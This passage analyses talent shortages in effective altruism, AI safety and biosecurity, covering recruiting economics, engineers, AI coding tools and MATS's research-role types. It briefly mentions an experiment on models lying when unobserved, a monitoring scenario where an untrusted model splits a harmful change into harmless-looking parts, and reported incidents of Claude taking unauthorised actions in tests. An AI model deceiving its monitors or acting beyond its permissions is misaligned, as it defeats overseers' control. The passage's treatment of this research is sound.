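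The draft's long-run advice can depend on very small differences. In one numerical example, labour ends up in direct work only because the share of people doing it grows by less than 0.04% a year. Under the draft's formula, raising the discount rate from 0.5% to 1% would send people into recruiting instead, because a less patient movement does more direct work early and increases it more slowly afterwards. Nobody knows these rates that precisely. The example also assumes that members leave at 5% a year.

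Neither version lets the movement reduce the risk of catastrophe through its own efforts, which is the purpose of existential-risk work. The models therefore don't count the value of acting now to prevent, say, a pandemic next year. They also ignore the possibility that good work attracts recruits. One reader suggested that many people accept longtermism only after joining the movement through global health, because longtermism has good arguments but no big tangible successes of its own. If so, direct work on existential risk may help recruitment more than the models imply.

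### A $2 million budget for one recruit

The leaders surveyed in 2024 valued a typical junior recruit to the movement at about $2 million on average. Rethink Priorities inferred that an annual budget of $2 million would seem justified for a project that each year brought in one such person who would not otherwise have joined. Even a 10% chance of one recruit might justify $200,000. But Rethink Priorities adds in a footnote that this does not necessarily follow, since a funder might also consider risk and what else the project's resources could achieve.

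At $2 million the project only breaks even, because the movement gives up as much as it gains, so that is the most a funder should pay. If another project could find an equally good recruit for $200,000, a funder should pay for that one first, and could get ten people for $2 million if that project could be repeated.

Suppose the project also employs one senior and two junior people who would otherwise have filled jobs that are now empty. By the survey's averages, those vacancies cost the other employers about $2 million in total, or about $660,000 a year if each person would have stayed for three years. The project's accounts don't include this cost.

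Dividing the credit between projects is harder. A student might join a reading group, go to a conference, get career advice and complete a fellowship before taking a job in biosecurity. If missing any one of these would have made her lose interest, all four projects were necessary. A funder who gave each project $2 million for recruiting her would then spend $8 million on one recruit. But if any one of them would have been enough, none made a difference by itself, and a funder who judged them separately could stop funding all four and lose her. To avoid both mistakes, funders need to evaluate such projects together.

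The $2 million figure also depends on the recruit achieving as much over her lifetime as a typical hire. She can do that only if someone hires her or she finds useful work elsewhere. In the earlier example, the field had two posts and three candidates, who would produce 10, 8 and 3 units of work. If the best two already had the posts, recruiting the third would add nothing. Recruiting someone who would produce 9 units would add only 1, unless the person she displaced also found something useful to do. The recruit would also need supervision from a limited number of senior staff.

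In the 10% case, a funder also can't easily tell that the chance is 10%. A project with a 10% chance of finding a recruit each year has a 59% chance of finding nobody in five years, compared with 90% for a project with a 2% chance. A funder that saw no recruits in five years would therefore learn fairly little about which kind of project it was paying for. If the chance was really 2%, a project with a budget of $200,000 a year would spend $10 million per recruit on average.

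### Why few leaders asked for movement builders

In 2018, 80,000 Hours asked leaders which stage of people's involvement most limited the good the community could do. Their main answer was that too few moderately engaged people became dedicated, followed by the need to help dedicated people achieve more. They thought reaching new people was less of a problem. Only 5 leaders wanted more movement builders and public figures for their own organisations, and only 8 thought the movement needed them, even though the answers about involvement seem to imply a need for more community builders.

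This result is partly due to the survey's wording, which put movement builders in the same option as public speakers, public figures and campaign leaders, who mostly reach new people. Leaders who thought enough people had already heard of effective altruism had little reason to choose that option. But movement builders can also help people who are already somewhat interested, such as a doctor deciding whether to leave her hospital for biosecurity, and that takes different skills. "One-on-one social skills and emotional intelligence" did slightly better, with 8 votes from leaders considering their own organisations and 9 from those considering the movement.

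The survey's examples of dedicated people probably explain more. They included people who worked at effective altruist organisations, did research in AI safety, biosecurity or economics, or earned to give on a very large scale. Someone who wanted such a career but couldn't get a job might therefore count as only moderately engaged. The applicant who made twenty unsuccessful attempts in 2018 was already enthusiastic enough and needed an employer with a vacancy and time to train them. On this reading, the many votes for managers and operations staff were also votes for more dedicated people, because organisations need managers and operations staff to grow. One leader asked for senior figures "to mentor junior people."

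Leaders may also have thought that the community already had enough builders. 80,000 Hours suspected that existing supply explained most of the low scores in the survey, and seven of the respondents themselves worked on building the movement. This is a guess, because nobody asked the leaders to reconcile their answers.

Nine people at animal and poverty organisations thought the main problem came earlier, in getting people interested and helping them take a first step, such as donating or becoming vegetarian. This may be because those causes can use almost any supporter, unlike a laboratory studying dangerous pathogens. 80,000 Hours agreed with the other leaders and shifted its own material towards helping people who were already involved. By 2026, however, people in AI safety were reporting a shortage of field-builders.

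### Dilution, and recruiting for its own sake

A larger movement can achieve less per member. In a foreword added in 2017, Cotton-Barratt wrote that he had left out the effort of communication and coordination, and that doubling a movement's size might do much less than double its value. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and twenty form 190. He thought some problems might need only a small community of people very well placed to help. In *Movement Development*, a talk making the strongest case against growth, Wiblin (2015) also considered the work of bringing new members up to speed.

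Later recruits may also be less able than earlier ones. The 2024 survey asked leaders to compare the top 1% of people who joined in the past year with the top 1% who joined three years earlier. The most common answer was that the newer group was less able to do good, though this was not a majority view and many saw no difference. Leaders were told to ignore differences in opportunity, but having three years to see what the earlier group could do may still have made that group look better.

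If recruiting newcomers has downsides, community builders have to be more careful about whom they recruit. The median respondent in 2024 thought outreach to current policymakers was five times as valuable as outreach to students at top universities, and outreach to very wealthy people 7.5 times as valuable. The fundraisers and communications staff among the respondents may have raised these figures. But serving officials have one clear advantage as recruits, since they need much less training than students. Recruits also don't all have to join effective altruism. The same respondents strongly agreed that AI safety should include many more people who are not interested in the movement.

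Another worry is that a movement might become very good at expanding but not at much else. Wildeford (2015), in *EA risks falling into a "meta trap". But we can avoid it*, described a kind of plan he had funded himself. A donor pays someone to find volunteer mentors, the mentors advise new student groups, the groups recruit students, and the students eventually earn money and donate it. If a plan like this has five steps that each work 80% of the time, it succeeds only about a third of the time. When it does succeed, it must achieve about three times as much as direct work to be equally good on average. Wildeford accepted that such plans could still be worthwhile, since each step might also multiply the benefit, but he wanted people to examine plans with more steps more carefully.

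He also worried about recruiting for its own sake. He imagined a "Club Club" that meets only to discuss how to find and keep its own members. Student groups could end up in a similar position if they taught their members that the best thing to do was to start more student groups. *Thoughts on the meta trap*, a later post, uses "meta" to mean promoting effective altruism in general in the hope that people will do useful projects later. This definition excludes research into which causes matter most, so Wildeford's objection doesn't apply to every kind of work that is one step removed from helping people.

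One reader thought that people are more often biased against indirect work, because its results are harder to see. The reader pointed out that most people once produced food, and that economies became richer as more of them worked on better ways to produce it. The reader agreed that a movement must stop recruiting at some point, but said this didn't settle whether it should recruit more now. Another replied that effective altruists seemed, if anything, too keen on indirect work. Neither gave figures. Wildeford did not think the movement had fallen into the trap.

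They also disagreed about how much direct work helps recruitment. Wildeford pointed out that GiveWell had spent little on marketing and attracted donors, including a large foundation, mainly through good research. The reader thought a few good examples were enough to attract people and that more would add little. The reader's argument is more convincing for a movement that already has such examples. In the same year, Cotton-Barratt thought there was too little credible work on existential risk to show anyone.

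Wildeford himself split his donations equally between direct work and projects that build the movement, though he didn't know whether half was the right share. He compared recruiting to sharpening an axe before cutting down a tree, without knowing how much time is left. Suppose one person recruits someone equally productive every two years, every recruit does the same, and they all switch to direct work at some point. If they switch after six years, eight people work for the last four years of a decade and supply 32 person-years. If they switch after eight years, sixteen people work for the last two and also supply 32. But if the catastrophe they hope to prevent comes after eight years instead of ten, switching after six years yields 16 person-years of direct work and switching after eight yields none.

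## Engineers: from low demand in 2018 to AI laboratories and biosecurity

In the 2018 leaders' survey, only two people thought the effective altruism movement would need more software developers over the next five years. In November 2021, an engineer at the AI company Anthropic wrote that a shortage of great engineers was limiting its safety research.

Web developers had been in wide demand in 2016, but 80,000 Hours suspected that the community had enough programmers by 2018. It warned that demand could easily change again.

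The swing in demand also partly reflects who answered the survey. The 2018 respondents came mostly from nonprofits and research institutes, with only one each from OpenAI and DeepMind. A charity with eight staff needs a website and perhaps a database, which leaves little work for a second developer. Many leaders asked for machine-learning expertise, a separate option in the survey, so they expected AI work to need technical people. But they may not have expected that ordinary software engineers could do so much of it.

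### What changed after GPT-3

In May 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that did surprisingly well at a wide range of tasks. In *AI safety needs great engineers* (2021), Andy Jones of Anthropic argued that GPT-3 had made experiments possible in AI safety. Researchers had previously only been able to predict what might go wrong with advanced AI, but now they could look for some of the same problems in a real, though weak, system and test possible solutions. These experiments required custom software of hundreds of thousands to millions of lines, and few people in AI safety had learned to handle projects of that size.

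A change like this can create a shortage even if nobody joins or leaves the field. In an earlier example, 90 researchers and 10 engineers were in balance because output was R^0.9 × E^0.1. Suppose experiments now need as much building as thinking, so output becomes R^0.5 × E^0.5. One more engineer is then worth nine researchers. In general, if output is R^a × E^(1−a), one more engineer is worth

((1 − a)/a) × (R/E)

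researchers. Reducing a from 0.9 to 0.7 is enough to make an engineer worth almost four.

Jones also thought the distinction between researchers and engineers was disappearing at industrial laboratories. Traditionally, researchers wrote a rough prototype and engineers made it reliable, but prototypes in AI safety had begun to need serious engineering from the start. The GPT-3 paper listed engineers as its first two authors, and one of the purest researchers at Anthropic had spent a week rewriting the software that its machines used to communicate. Jones believed that many engineers still had the old arrangement in mind, so they applied for research posts and did badly because those posts tested their weaker skills.

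His test for applicants was whether they could, with a few weeks' work, add a feature or fix a serious bug in a major open-source machine-learning library such as PyTorch, whose maintainers review each proposed change. He also asked people he met what they thought about AI and the future, hoping for a careful answer. He welcomed but did not require familiarity with research papers and experience with distributed systems, which spread work over many machines.

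Jones was recruiting for his own employer and gave no figures for vacancies or applicants. He said that several other safety organisations felt the same, which gives his view some support, but they were hiring too. The 2018 survey and Jones could both have been right, because his test would exclude many working programmers. The community may have had plenty of people who could program but few who could pass that test.

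A year later, Ought's *AI safety needs great product builders* (2022) extended his claim to web developers, designers, product managers and founders. Ought was a nonprofit building a research assistant that used language models.

### Experiments and safeguards

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether language models lie more often when they think nobody is checking. She tests five models on 20 versions of a scenario, with 1,000 conversations for each combination. At 30 seconds each, these 100,000 conversations would take nearly five weeks to run one after another. An engineer could run 100 at a time and finish in about eight hours, but would need software that spreads the conversations over many machines, detects when a machine fails and reruns only the conversations that were lost.

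The software must also keep the comparison fair. If a bug cuts off the end of every long prompt, the models may never receive the sentence telling them that someone is checking. The researcher could then wrongly conclude that checking makes no difference.

An engineer at a large laboratory would also have to work within an enormous amount of existing code. In 2024, yams, Carson Jones and colleagues reported for MATS that virtually every role at these laboratories required very strong software skills, and that many developers "risk drowning" in the codebase. Small safety organisations most wanted people who could run experiments quickly, followed by machine-learning engineers. Someone who would struggle at a large laboratory might be very useful in a group of eight people, but groups that small were generally short of money to hire.

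In late 2025 hiring managers were still telling MATS that applicants had trouble finding their way around large codebases. Applicants also needed to judge how long their code had to last, because code that many colleagues will build on for years has to be tidier than a script that answers one question. MATS suggested giving trainees access to shared computing clusters and large codebases, where they could practise making changes alongside other people.

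Building safeguards into products requires more experience than research does. A safety researcher might show that a filter can recognise requests for help making a dangerous pathogen. Someone else then has to make it work for millions of customers without making the product worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right.

Suppose the filter catches 95% of dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless ones. These might be good results in a paper. But if a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous, the filter stops 95 dangerous requests and blocks about 50,000 harmless ones. Many of the people it turns away may be biology students. An engineer could add a second, slower check for the requests the filter flags, but then has to make sure it doesn't delay everyone else and still works after the company updates the model.

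According to MATS, nobody can study this work outside the leading AI companies, and it takes skills that engineers usually develop over years in industry. The companies fill these jobs mostly with their own engineers, who already know the systems. Outsiders from a training programme have a better chance of getting research jobs, especially if they know how to evaluate language models or care strongly about safety.

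Internal hiring makes it hard for an outsider to help fill a shortage of safeguard engineers. An outsider could join a company as an ordinary engineer and transfer later, but the transfer may never happen. Ordinary engineering posts at famous AI companies probably attract many good applicants, so until the transfer the newcomer is quite replaceable and may be helping to make AI more capable.

### What 3,654 job postings show

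Job advertisements are a better record of what employers wanted than Jones's impressions. In 2026 a field-builder analysed 3,654 postings in AI safety and security, from 540 organisations, that appeared on the 80,000 Hours job board between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026. 80,000 Hours labels each posting with one or a few main skills, and the analyst counted these labels. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a posting can have several labels.

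| Employer | Postings | Information security | Software engineering | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI laboratories | 645 | 48.7% | 39.2% | 37.1% |
| UK AI Security Institute | 215 | Not given | 33% | 54.4% |
| Other public institutions | 171 | Not given | 11.7% | 40% |
| Universities | 229 | 19.7% | At least 10% | 85.6% |
| All postings | 3,654 | 18.7% | 20.7% | 43% |

Information security means protecting computer systems and data from intruders. At an AI laboratory, the data include the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief could use them to run a copy. The laboratories asked for both security and software engineering in a fifth of their postings, and for at least one of the two in about two-thirds. Anthropic accounted for 253 of the 645 postings, but its percentages were close to those of the whole group.

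The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, advertised for software engineers almost three times as often as other public institutions did. Most of these jobs also required research skills. This fits Jones's view that experiments had brought engineering and research together, although some research jobs elsewhere required no engineering.

The figures have several weaknesses. Employers fill some jobs, probably including many senior ones, without advertising them, and advertise others elsewhere. One posting may cover several hires, and an employer may post the same job twice. The labels show only the main skills, so a research job that involves daily programming may carry no engineering label.

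The analyst's category of AI laboratories covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. For Google, it includes jobs outside Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory. More than half of all the postings fall outside the analyst's four groups of employers (laboratories, universities, public institutions and nonprofits). 80,000 Hours lists only jobs it considers promising, so the 48.7% describes the laboratory jobs it chose, not all the jobs the laboratories were trying to fill. If it listed more security jobs because it decided security mattered more, the percentage would rise even if the laboratories' hiring stayed the same.

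Even a perfect count of advertised jobs would measure demand rather than shortage. Suppose an institute advertises 40 research jobs and fills each within a month from hundreds of applications, while its five security jobs stay open for a year. The institute is short of security staff, even though it advertised far more research jobs. Identifying a shortage requires knowing how many suitable people applied, how long the jobs stayed open and how much the employer had to pay to fill them.

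A laboratory can also move one of its own engineers into safeguard work without advertising the job, so the count of postings may understate the demand for experienced engineers.

The analyst thought that information security was worth learning, partly because AI safety career advice and training programmes rarely emphasise it. That is a reason to expect a shortage, but banks, governments and software companies also train security engineers. A laboratory that doesn't need them to have thought much about AI can hire them away with higher pay. It would then have a shortage only if it needed unusually good or unusually trustworthy engineers.

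### Masks, buildings and detectors

Biosecurity lacked engineers who could work on physical technology. Most people in longtermist biosecurity had trained in biology, epidemiology, medicine or public policy. In *Biosecurity needs engineers and materials scientists* (2021), Will Bradshaw argued that many of the best defences were physical, such as better masks, ventilation and ultraviolet light that disinfects the air. His call for engineers did not include software engineers.

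He preferred these defences for two reasons. First, a good mask blocks any airborne pathogen, while a vaccine usually works against only one or a few related ones, and an attacker may be able to alter the pathogen to get around it. Second, engineers can design a better mask without working out how to make a pathogen more dangerous, which is a constant worry in biological research.

One reader asked for evidence that engineers were lacking, since the article gave more support for the inventions than for the shortage. Other participants could add only their own impressions. One said they would be much more excited to meet another engineer than another biologist or policy advocate, because engineers were so rare in the field, but they didn't know how many engineers it would take to change this. An old 80,000 Hours article may have contributed to the problem by saying that people committed to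 working as engineers might do best by earning to give. Todd said he hoped to update it.

The following month, Snyder-Beattie and Alley's *Concrete Biosecurity Projects (some of which could be big)* gave engineers a list of things to build. They thought most of the projects could each reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by more than 1% of its current level. If that risk is 1% this century, such a project could cut it by more than 0.01 percentage points. They agreed with Bradshaw that biological expertise was often not the bottleneck, and advised technically minded newcomers to consider other kinds of engineering.

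Some readers wondered why nobody had published such a list years earlier. One answer was that the field had first needed "disentanglement", the work Flynn thought was missing in AI policy. Another was that biosecurity researchers had been wary of newcomers because they worried about spreading dangerous information. Engineers could do little for the field until somebody had decided what they should build and judged it safe to discuss.

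Snyder-Beattie runs biosecurity grantmaking at Open Philanthropy. By August 2025, when he spoke to Wiblin, he had a four-part plan: protective equipment, safer buildings, early detection and medical countermeasures. The table compares the 2022 list with that plan and with what his team was asking for in 2026.

| Project in 2022 | Original goal | Position in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early detection | Sample travellers and scan for unknown pathogens, for under $50 million a year | Part of the plan; a group called SecureBio is building such a system |
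| Protective equipment | A new suit cheap enough for the US government to buy 100 million | Part of the plan, but now based on simple reusable masks |
| Sterilisation | Ultraviolet light, antimicrobial surfaces and similar methods | Part of the plan for safer buildings |
| Refuges | Bunkers costing roughly $100–300 million each | Not one of the four parts; interest has moved to converting ordinary bedrooms |
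| Medical countermeasures | Not yet ready to recommend for large projects | Part of the plan, but secondary because they take so long |
| Biological weapons treaty | More staff and creative ways to detect violations | Not one of the four parts |

The largest change was in protective equipment. In 2022 Snyder-Beattie and Alley wanted materials scientists and designers to invent a new kind of suit. By 2025 Snyder-Beattie preferred elastomeric respirators, which are rubbery masks with replaceable filters. He hoped to get the price down to $10 or less. At $10, a mask with a 20-year shelf life would cost 50 cents a year to keep in reserve, and 30 million masks for people who must go outside in a catastrophe would cost $300 million, which philanthropists could afford. He was hiring specialists in manufacturing and logistics, since the masks would have to reach power-plant workers' doorsteps within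 days.

Some engineering problems remain. His team wants a design for turning a bedroom into a clean room with fans, filters and tape. The design needs to reduce airborne particles a thousandfold for at least a week. Rough tests using only tape and towels have achieved about a thirtyfold reduction in the particles that are hardest to filter. The team also wants a sensor that people could wear inside a mask to check that the mask works, ideally for less than $1. Existing sensors typically cost thousands of dollars.

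It is less clear that engineers are still what biosecurity most lacks. One of Snyder-Beattie's colleagues wrote in 2026 that technical expertise was rarely the main obstacle, and that the field was especially short of people who would take charge of a project and finish it. Snyder-Beattie and Alley had already suspected in 2022 that executives might be the scarcest. None of them cited hiring data, which would be hard to collect in such a small field. Snyder-Beattie estimated that fewer than 100 people were working full-time on the worst risks in 2025, and his colleague counted about 160 in 2026, so even ten good engineers would make a noticeable difference.

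### Whether AI coding removes the need

AI tools now write much of the software that safety research depends on. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic counted the lines added to its production systems that it could attribute to Claude. It calls the figure conservative because its records have gaps and people did not write all the remaining lines by hand.

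The typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of what engineers get done, and the company says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, the median estimate among 130 of its research staff was that they produced about four times as much with its newest model as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Outsiders can't check these figures, which come from the company that sells the model.

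Even a fourfold gain doesn't mean that a laboratory needs a quarter as many engineers. Go back to the field of 90 researchers and 10 engineers, and suppose tools multiply each engineer's work by k. Using the function in which σ measures how easily one kind of work replaces the other, one more engineer is worth

k^(1 − 1/σ) × (R/E)^(1/σ)

researchers. With k = 4, the value falls from 81 researchers to about 20 if σ is 0.5, stays at 9 if σ is 1, and rises from 3 to 6 if σ is 2. The tools therefore ease a shortage when researchers depend heavily on engineers. When the two can replace each other more easily, better tools make engineers more attractive to hire.

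This assumes that the tools help only engineers. If they help researchers just as much, the relative value of the two stays the same. But a researcher who can get Claude to code her experiment may no longer need an engineer for it. The two kinds of work would then be easier to substitute for each other, which would reduce the premium on engineers.

The parts of the job that have not sped up also limit the gain. Suppose a task takes ten hours: two to decide what to build, six to write the code and two to review it. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the task takes 4.6 hours, so the engineer finishes a little over twice as many tasks. Reviewing now takes up 43% of the time instead of 20%. Even if the writing took no time at all, the engineer could finish only two and a half times as many. At Anthropic, human code review has become a new bottleneck. The company also uses Claude to review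 code, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chat service.

Experience is especially useful for reviewing AI-written code. The people MATS interviewed in late 2025 said senior engineers gained far more from AI tools than juniors did. A senior engineer notices when Claude has put the same rule in five places, and tells it to use one. A junior may accept the code because it works today, leaving colleagues to rewrite it when the rule changes. The interviewees' organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years.

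The tools have improved since those interviews. Many Anthropic staff think Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and roughly as good by mid-2026, though not all agree. If so, juniors may have fewer bad designs to catch. But someone still has to decide what the software should do and whether a safety test measures the right thing. Claude's judgement in choosing goals remains much weaker. Laboratories that hire fewer juniors now could also cause a shortage of senior engineers later, because today's senior engineers learned much of their judgement in junior jobs.

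Anthropic's staffing suggests that it still needs experienced people for some of this work. At the end of August 2026 it disclosed several incidents in which Claude had taken unauthorised actions during tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it had paused some training environments while it did the security engineering needed to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the closed systems in which it tests models.

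Anthropic also said it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Fortune (2026) reported that the move began in April, so it was not a response to the August disclosures. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* describes the move as temporary. Among other changes, Anthropic cut off most outbound internet traffic from its systems and reduced the number of people with standing access to model weights.

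In May, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's new code, yet the company wanted many more engineers on security and related work than it had assigned before. AI tools may have made it easier to move engineers off product work, though that explanation isn't in any of the reports. Anthropic found these engineers among its existing staff, much as MATS says laboratories do for safeguard work, so the demand created few openings for outsiders.

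## Research leads, experimenters and managers in AI safety teams

A safety research team with all the engineers it needs can still get little done if nobody decides which experiments are worth running or, once the team grows, manages the people who run them. MATS, whose fellowship pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, has twice interviewed employers about which of these people they lack.

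### Two rounds of interviews

MATS first set out to test a common claim in the field that AI safety mainly lacked research leaders. In the winter and spring of 2024, its staff held 31 interviews of half an hour to two hours with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, policy experts and others. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, yams, Jones and colleagues reported that the claim was only partly true. It mostly fitted medium-sized organisations whose leaders were overstretched, and even there, skill with people often mattered more than original ideas.

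John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for the second round in the last quarter of 2025, analysed their answers and wrote the report. MATS calls it a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and the same is true of the 2024 report. When either report attributes a view to most organisations, readers can't tell whether that means 60% of them or 95%.

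The people interviewed in 2024 spoke on condition of anonymity, which probably made them franker but means nobody outside MATS can check who they were. MATS chose the organisations for the 2025 round from its own knowledge of the field, so it will have missed any it had never heard of. MATS also has an interest in the results, since it trains people for these jobs and both reports end by inviting donations.

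In interviews, people can explain why they want someone, which is an advantage over the leaders' surveys. The MATS reports are most useful for these explanations.

### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

yams and colleagues sort researchers into three types. An invented project shows what each would do. Suppose a team wants to use a weak AI model that it trusts to check computer code written by a stronger model that it doesn't trust.

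Connectors originate research agendas. They link theory to experiments, and choose experiments based on their own ideas about how AI might go wrong. The Connector on this team started the project. She had noticed that most of her colleagues were trying to make the strong model trustworthy, and she asked what anyone could do if they failed. She read about how auditors catch fraud and concluded that a dishonest model might split a harmful change into several that look harmless. She then designed a first experiment to test whether the weak model would notice.

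Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next. For example, an Iterator testing whether a weak model can find flaws in code might plant 200 flaws and find that the model catches only 70. By the afternoon, he notices that most of the missed flaws are in long files. He splits the files, reruns the test overnight, and has another idea ready in case that doesn't help.

Amplifiers know enough to do useful research but are better at managing people and projects, or at communicating. For example, an Amplifier might notice that two colleagues are building the same set of test files and give one of them other work. She might also find more computing time for the team, or persuade a third colleague to drop a favourite experiment that would delay the paper by two months.

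On the podcast Into AI Safety, Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS and worked on the 2024 report, compares Amplifiers to technical program managers at software companies. These managers may write little code, but they have to understand the people who write it. He distinguishes Amplifiers from operations staff, who have usually done less research or engineering. MATS describes its own research managers, who support its trainees, as Amplifiers.

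The types blur with experience, and the middle one, the Iterator, is easy to misunderstand. Jacob Haimes, who hosts the podcast, passed on a friend's worry that training so many Iterators was like training paralegals when the field needed lawyers. Kidd replied that an Iterator forms and tests original hypotheses, but within an established line of research. He gave the example of his own physics doctorate, in which he tested new ideas about existing theories but invented no new theories. Haimes had also worked with one or two MATS graduates who were technically strong but weak at forming and testing hypotheses rigorously. An employer that defines "Iterator" differently from MATS can reject many people MATS counts as Iterators and still report a shortage.

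### Why need changes with size

In 2024 the answers depended heavily on what kind of organisation the interviewee worked for.

| Employer or funder | Wanted most | Wanted next | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI laboratories | Iterators | Amplifiers | A long backlog of experiments |
| Organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers | The founder already has an agenda |
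| Organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators | Too few people to manage a growing staff |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors | Existing agendas seemed more promising than new ones |

Universities also mostly wanted Iterators, though they valued Connectors more than laboratories and small organisations did. Academics study many kinds of AI and like research that relates today's models to older work. MATS did not have enough interviews with governance organisations to include them.

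A small organisation usually forms around one Connector who wants a team to pursue her ideas. She needs people to run the experiments, and she generally can't afford a manager. She can manage four or five staff herself.

Suppose a research lead spends three hours a week supervising each person. Five staff take 15 hours, which leaves 25 hours of a 40-hour week for research. Twelve staff take 36 hours, which leaves four. If she then hires two Amplifiers to supervise six people each, she supervises only the Amplifiers and gets 30 hours back. These numbers are invented, but the pattern fits the interviews, in which organisations seemed to develop a strong need for Amplifiers as they approached about 20 staff.

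Several growing organisations were looking for an Amplifier with strong research vision, but found that people with vision tended to be worse at compromise, which the job required. Since the existing leaders could supply the vision, the requirements were fairly modest. These organisations mainly looked for people who were good with colleagues and knew something about AI safety.

### More Iterators, or more valuable managers

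The table ranks what employers wanted, not how much one more person of each type would add. One of the 2024 report's authors explained in the discussion below it that many interviewees said something like "I want 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them, and 1-2 connectors." An organisation that wants five times as many Iterators as Amplifiers may still gain more from one more Amplifier than from one more Iterator.

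The author estimated that one manager lets an organisation hire 5 to 10 more Iterators. If the manager is credited with about half of their output, he or she is worth 2.5 to 5 employees. This holds only if the organisation couldn't have hired those people otherwise and can find them once it has the manager. The half share is also a guess.

A member of the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of AI models objected to the claim that laboratories mostly wanted Iterators. The team considered managers its most important hire and expected a shortage of them to limit its growth. The team member also thought the report paid too little attention to research engineers, without whom one of the team's recent papers would have been impossible. The author replied that the report described laboratories in general, and that research engineers were mostly Iterators with different technical skills.

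Anthropic was short of managers partly because of how it had defined the job. The team wanted someone who had worked in research or engineering, had managed people and projects, and was enthusiastic about its research agenda. If one candidate in five meets each condition, and the conditions are independent, fewer than one in a hundred meets all three. The author predicted that Anthropic would relax the requirements if the shortage became severe enough. DeepMind had already done something similar by having different people manage staff and lead research.

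AI safety teams struggle to find managers, even though managers are far more common in the general population than people who understand AI safety. yams and colleagues report that organisations often successfully hire Amplifiers who have had little involvement in the field. But too few were coming from outside it, and too few researchers were moving into management.

80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* suggests one cause is that people who care about the problem generally want to do research themselves, not manage someone else's. It adds that a good research manager need not be a great researcher, and that project managers and executive coaches can do the job well. 80,000 Hours says other leaders in the field had told it similar things, but it wrote the article after speaking to Kidd, so its account is only partly independent of MATS.

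Kidd said that relatively few MATS graduates had become Amplifiers and that the field had no clear way of training them. A programme that selects people for their research ability will produce more researchers than managers. Amplifiers also have different things to learn, because their job is to help other people do better work, and it can take a long time to find out whether they have succeeded.

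### The surplus of would-be Connectors

Few organisations wanted Connectors in 2024, although many applicants to MATS and similar programmes hoped to become one. When MATS asked one interviewee whether their organisation could use another person with big ideas, they said the ideas would have to be really good, because there were "a lot of 'idea guys' around who don't actually have very good ideas." Most organisations would have made an exception for an experienced researcher with a strong record.

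Connectors take a long time to become useful, which is part of the difficulty. An Iterator with proven technical skill may need six months or more of training, but can then contribute to someone else's project while still learning. A Connector learns mainly by arguing about AI safety with experts, who have little time. Most interviewees thought that even recognising a promising Connector took several experts and usually weeks of conversation. MATS therefore decided in 2024 to favour Iterators when choosing trainees, while trying not to select against Amplifiers.

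One reader pointed out that surveys of existing organisations can seriously understate the need for Connectors. Asking an organisation how many it needs is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. If ten small organisations each had one Connector and three vacancies for Iterators, a survey would find demand for 30 Iterators and no more Connectors. But an eleventh Connector with a good agenda might found another organisation and create several jobs that the survey could not have counted.

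The authors deliberately said little about what new organisations would need. This is a large omission, because founding organisations is one of the main things successful Connectors do. A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* thought the best organisations had come from people who wrote a lot and developed a good understanding of the problems while running their organisations, which sounds much like a Connector. But a new Connector would still need funding, and the funders MATS interviewed preferred proposals on a few established agendas to many speculative ones.

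Whether the field needs more Connectors also depends on how good its existing ideas are. Kidd said that the people running research groups consistently told him they had more ideas than they could test. Some critics think all of these ideas will fail and that only radically new ones can help. Kidd asks how these critics would recognise a good idea, since their objections are general enough to rule out any idea. That is a fair reply to a sweeping dismissal, but it doesn't show that the present ideas are good enough. Heads of research groups are also poor judges of this, because they usually founded or joined their group for the idea it pursues.

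Another reader expected diminishing returns from adding Iterators to an approach that already has 100 people. One author replied that they thought each of the interviewees' agendas could absorb more than 100 further Iterators, given enough managers and, to a lesser extent, enough money. But the author agreed that the mix mattered, and guessed that five Iterators, one Amplifier and one Connector would achieve more together than 30 Iterators. If that guess is even roughly right, the three types make each other much more productive.

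### Too few seniors to supervise the juniors

By late 2025, employers were telling MATS that plenty of talented junior researchers were entering AI safety, but there were too few senior people to supervise them. Effective altruist leaders had named much the same lack of supervision in 2019.

Suppose the field has 20 senior researchers, who can each supervise three juniors, and 100 juniors who want to work in it. The seniors can supervise only 60 juniors, so 40 are left without a place. An additional junior would at best take a place from someone else, while an additional senior would create three more places. Supervising all 100 juniors would require 14 more seniors.

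The field can also produce its own seniors. If ten of the 60 supervised juniors learn to work independently, they free ten places and open 30 more, enough for the 40 who were waiting. But that could take years, and it requires someone to take on juniors who still need help.

Most employers hired people who needed very little supervision, usually experienced researchers who could set their own agenda and contribute immediately. This makes sense for an employer with few places. Suppose one applicant would produce 10 units of work a year and take up a full place, while another would produce 8 and take up half a place. People like the second applicant produce 16 units per place, so the employer prefers them even though the first applicant would produce more individually. But if every employer reasons like this, nobody trains the first applicant, and the shortage of senior staff continues.

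A shortage of supervisors also makes employers more afraid of hiring the wrong person. They most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, followed by a recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they knew. These counted for more than degrees, interviews or even publications. One complaint about ordinary academic references was that "every professor says their students are brilliant". Some interviewees wanted mentors on training programmes to rate every trainee in the same way, on qualities such as independence, speed and research taste.

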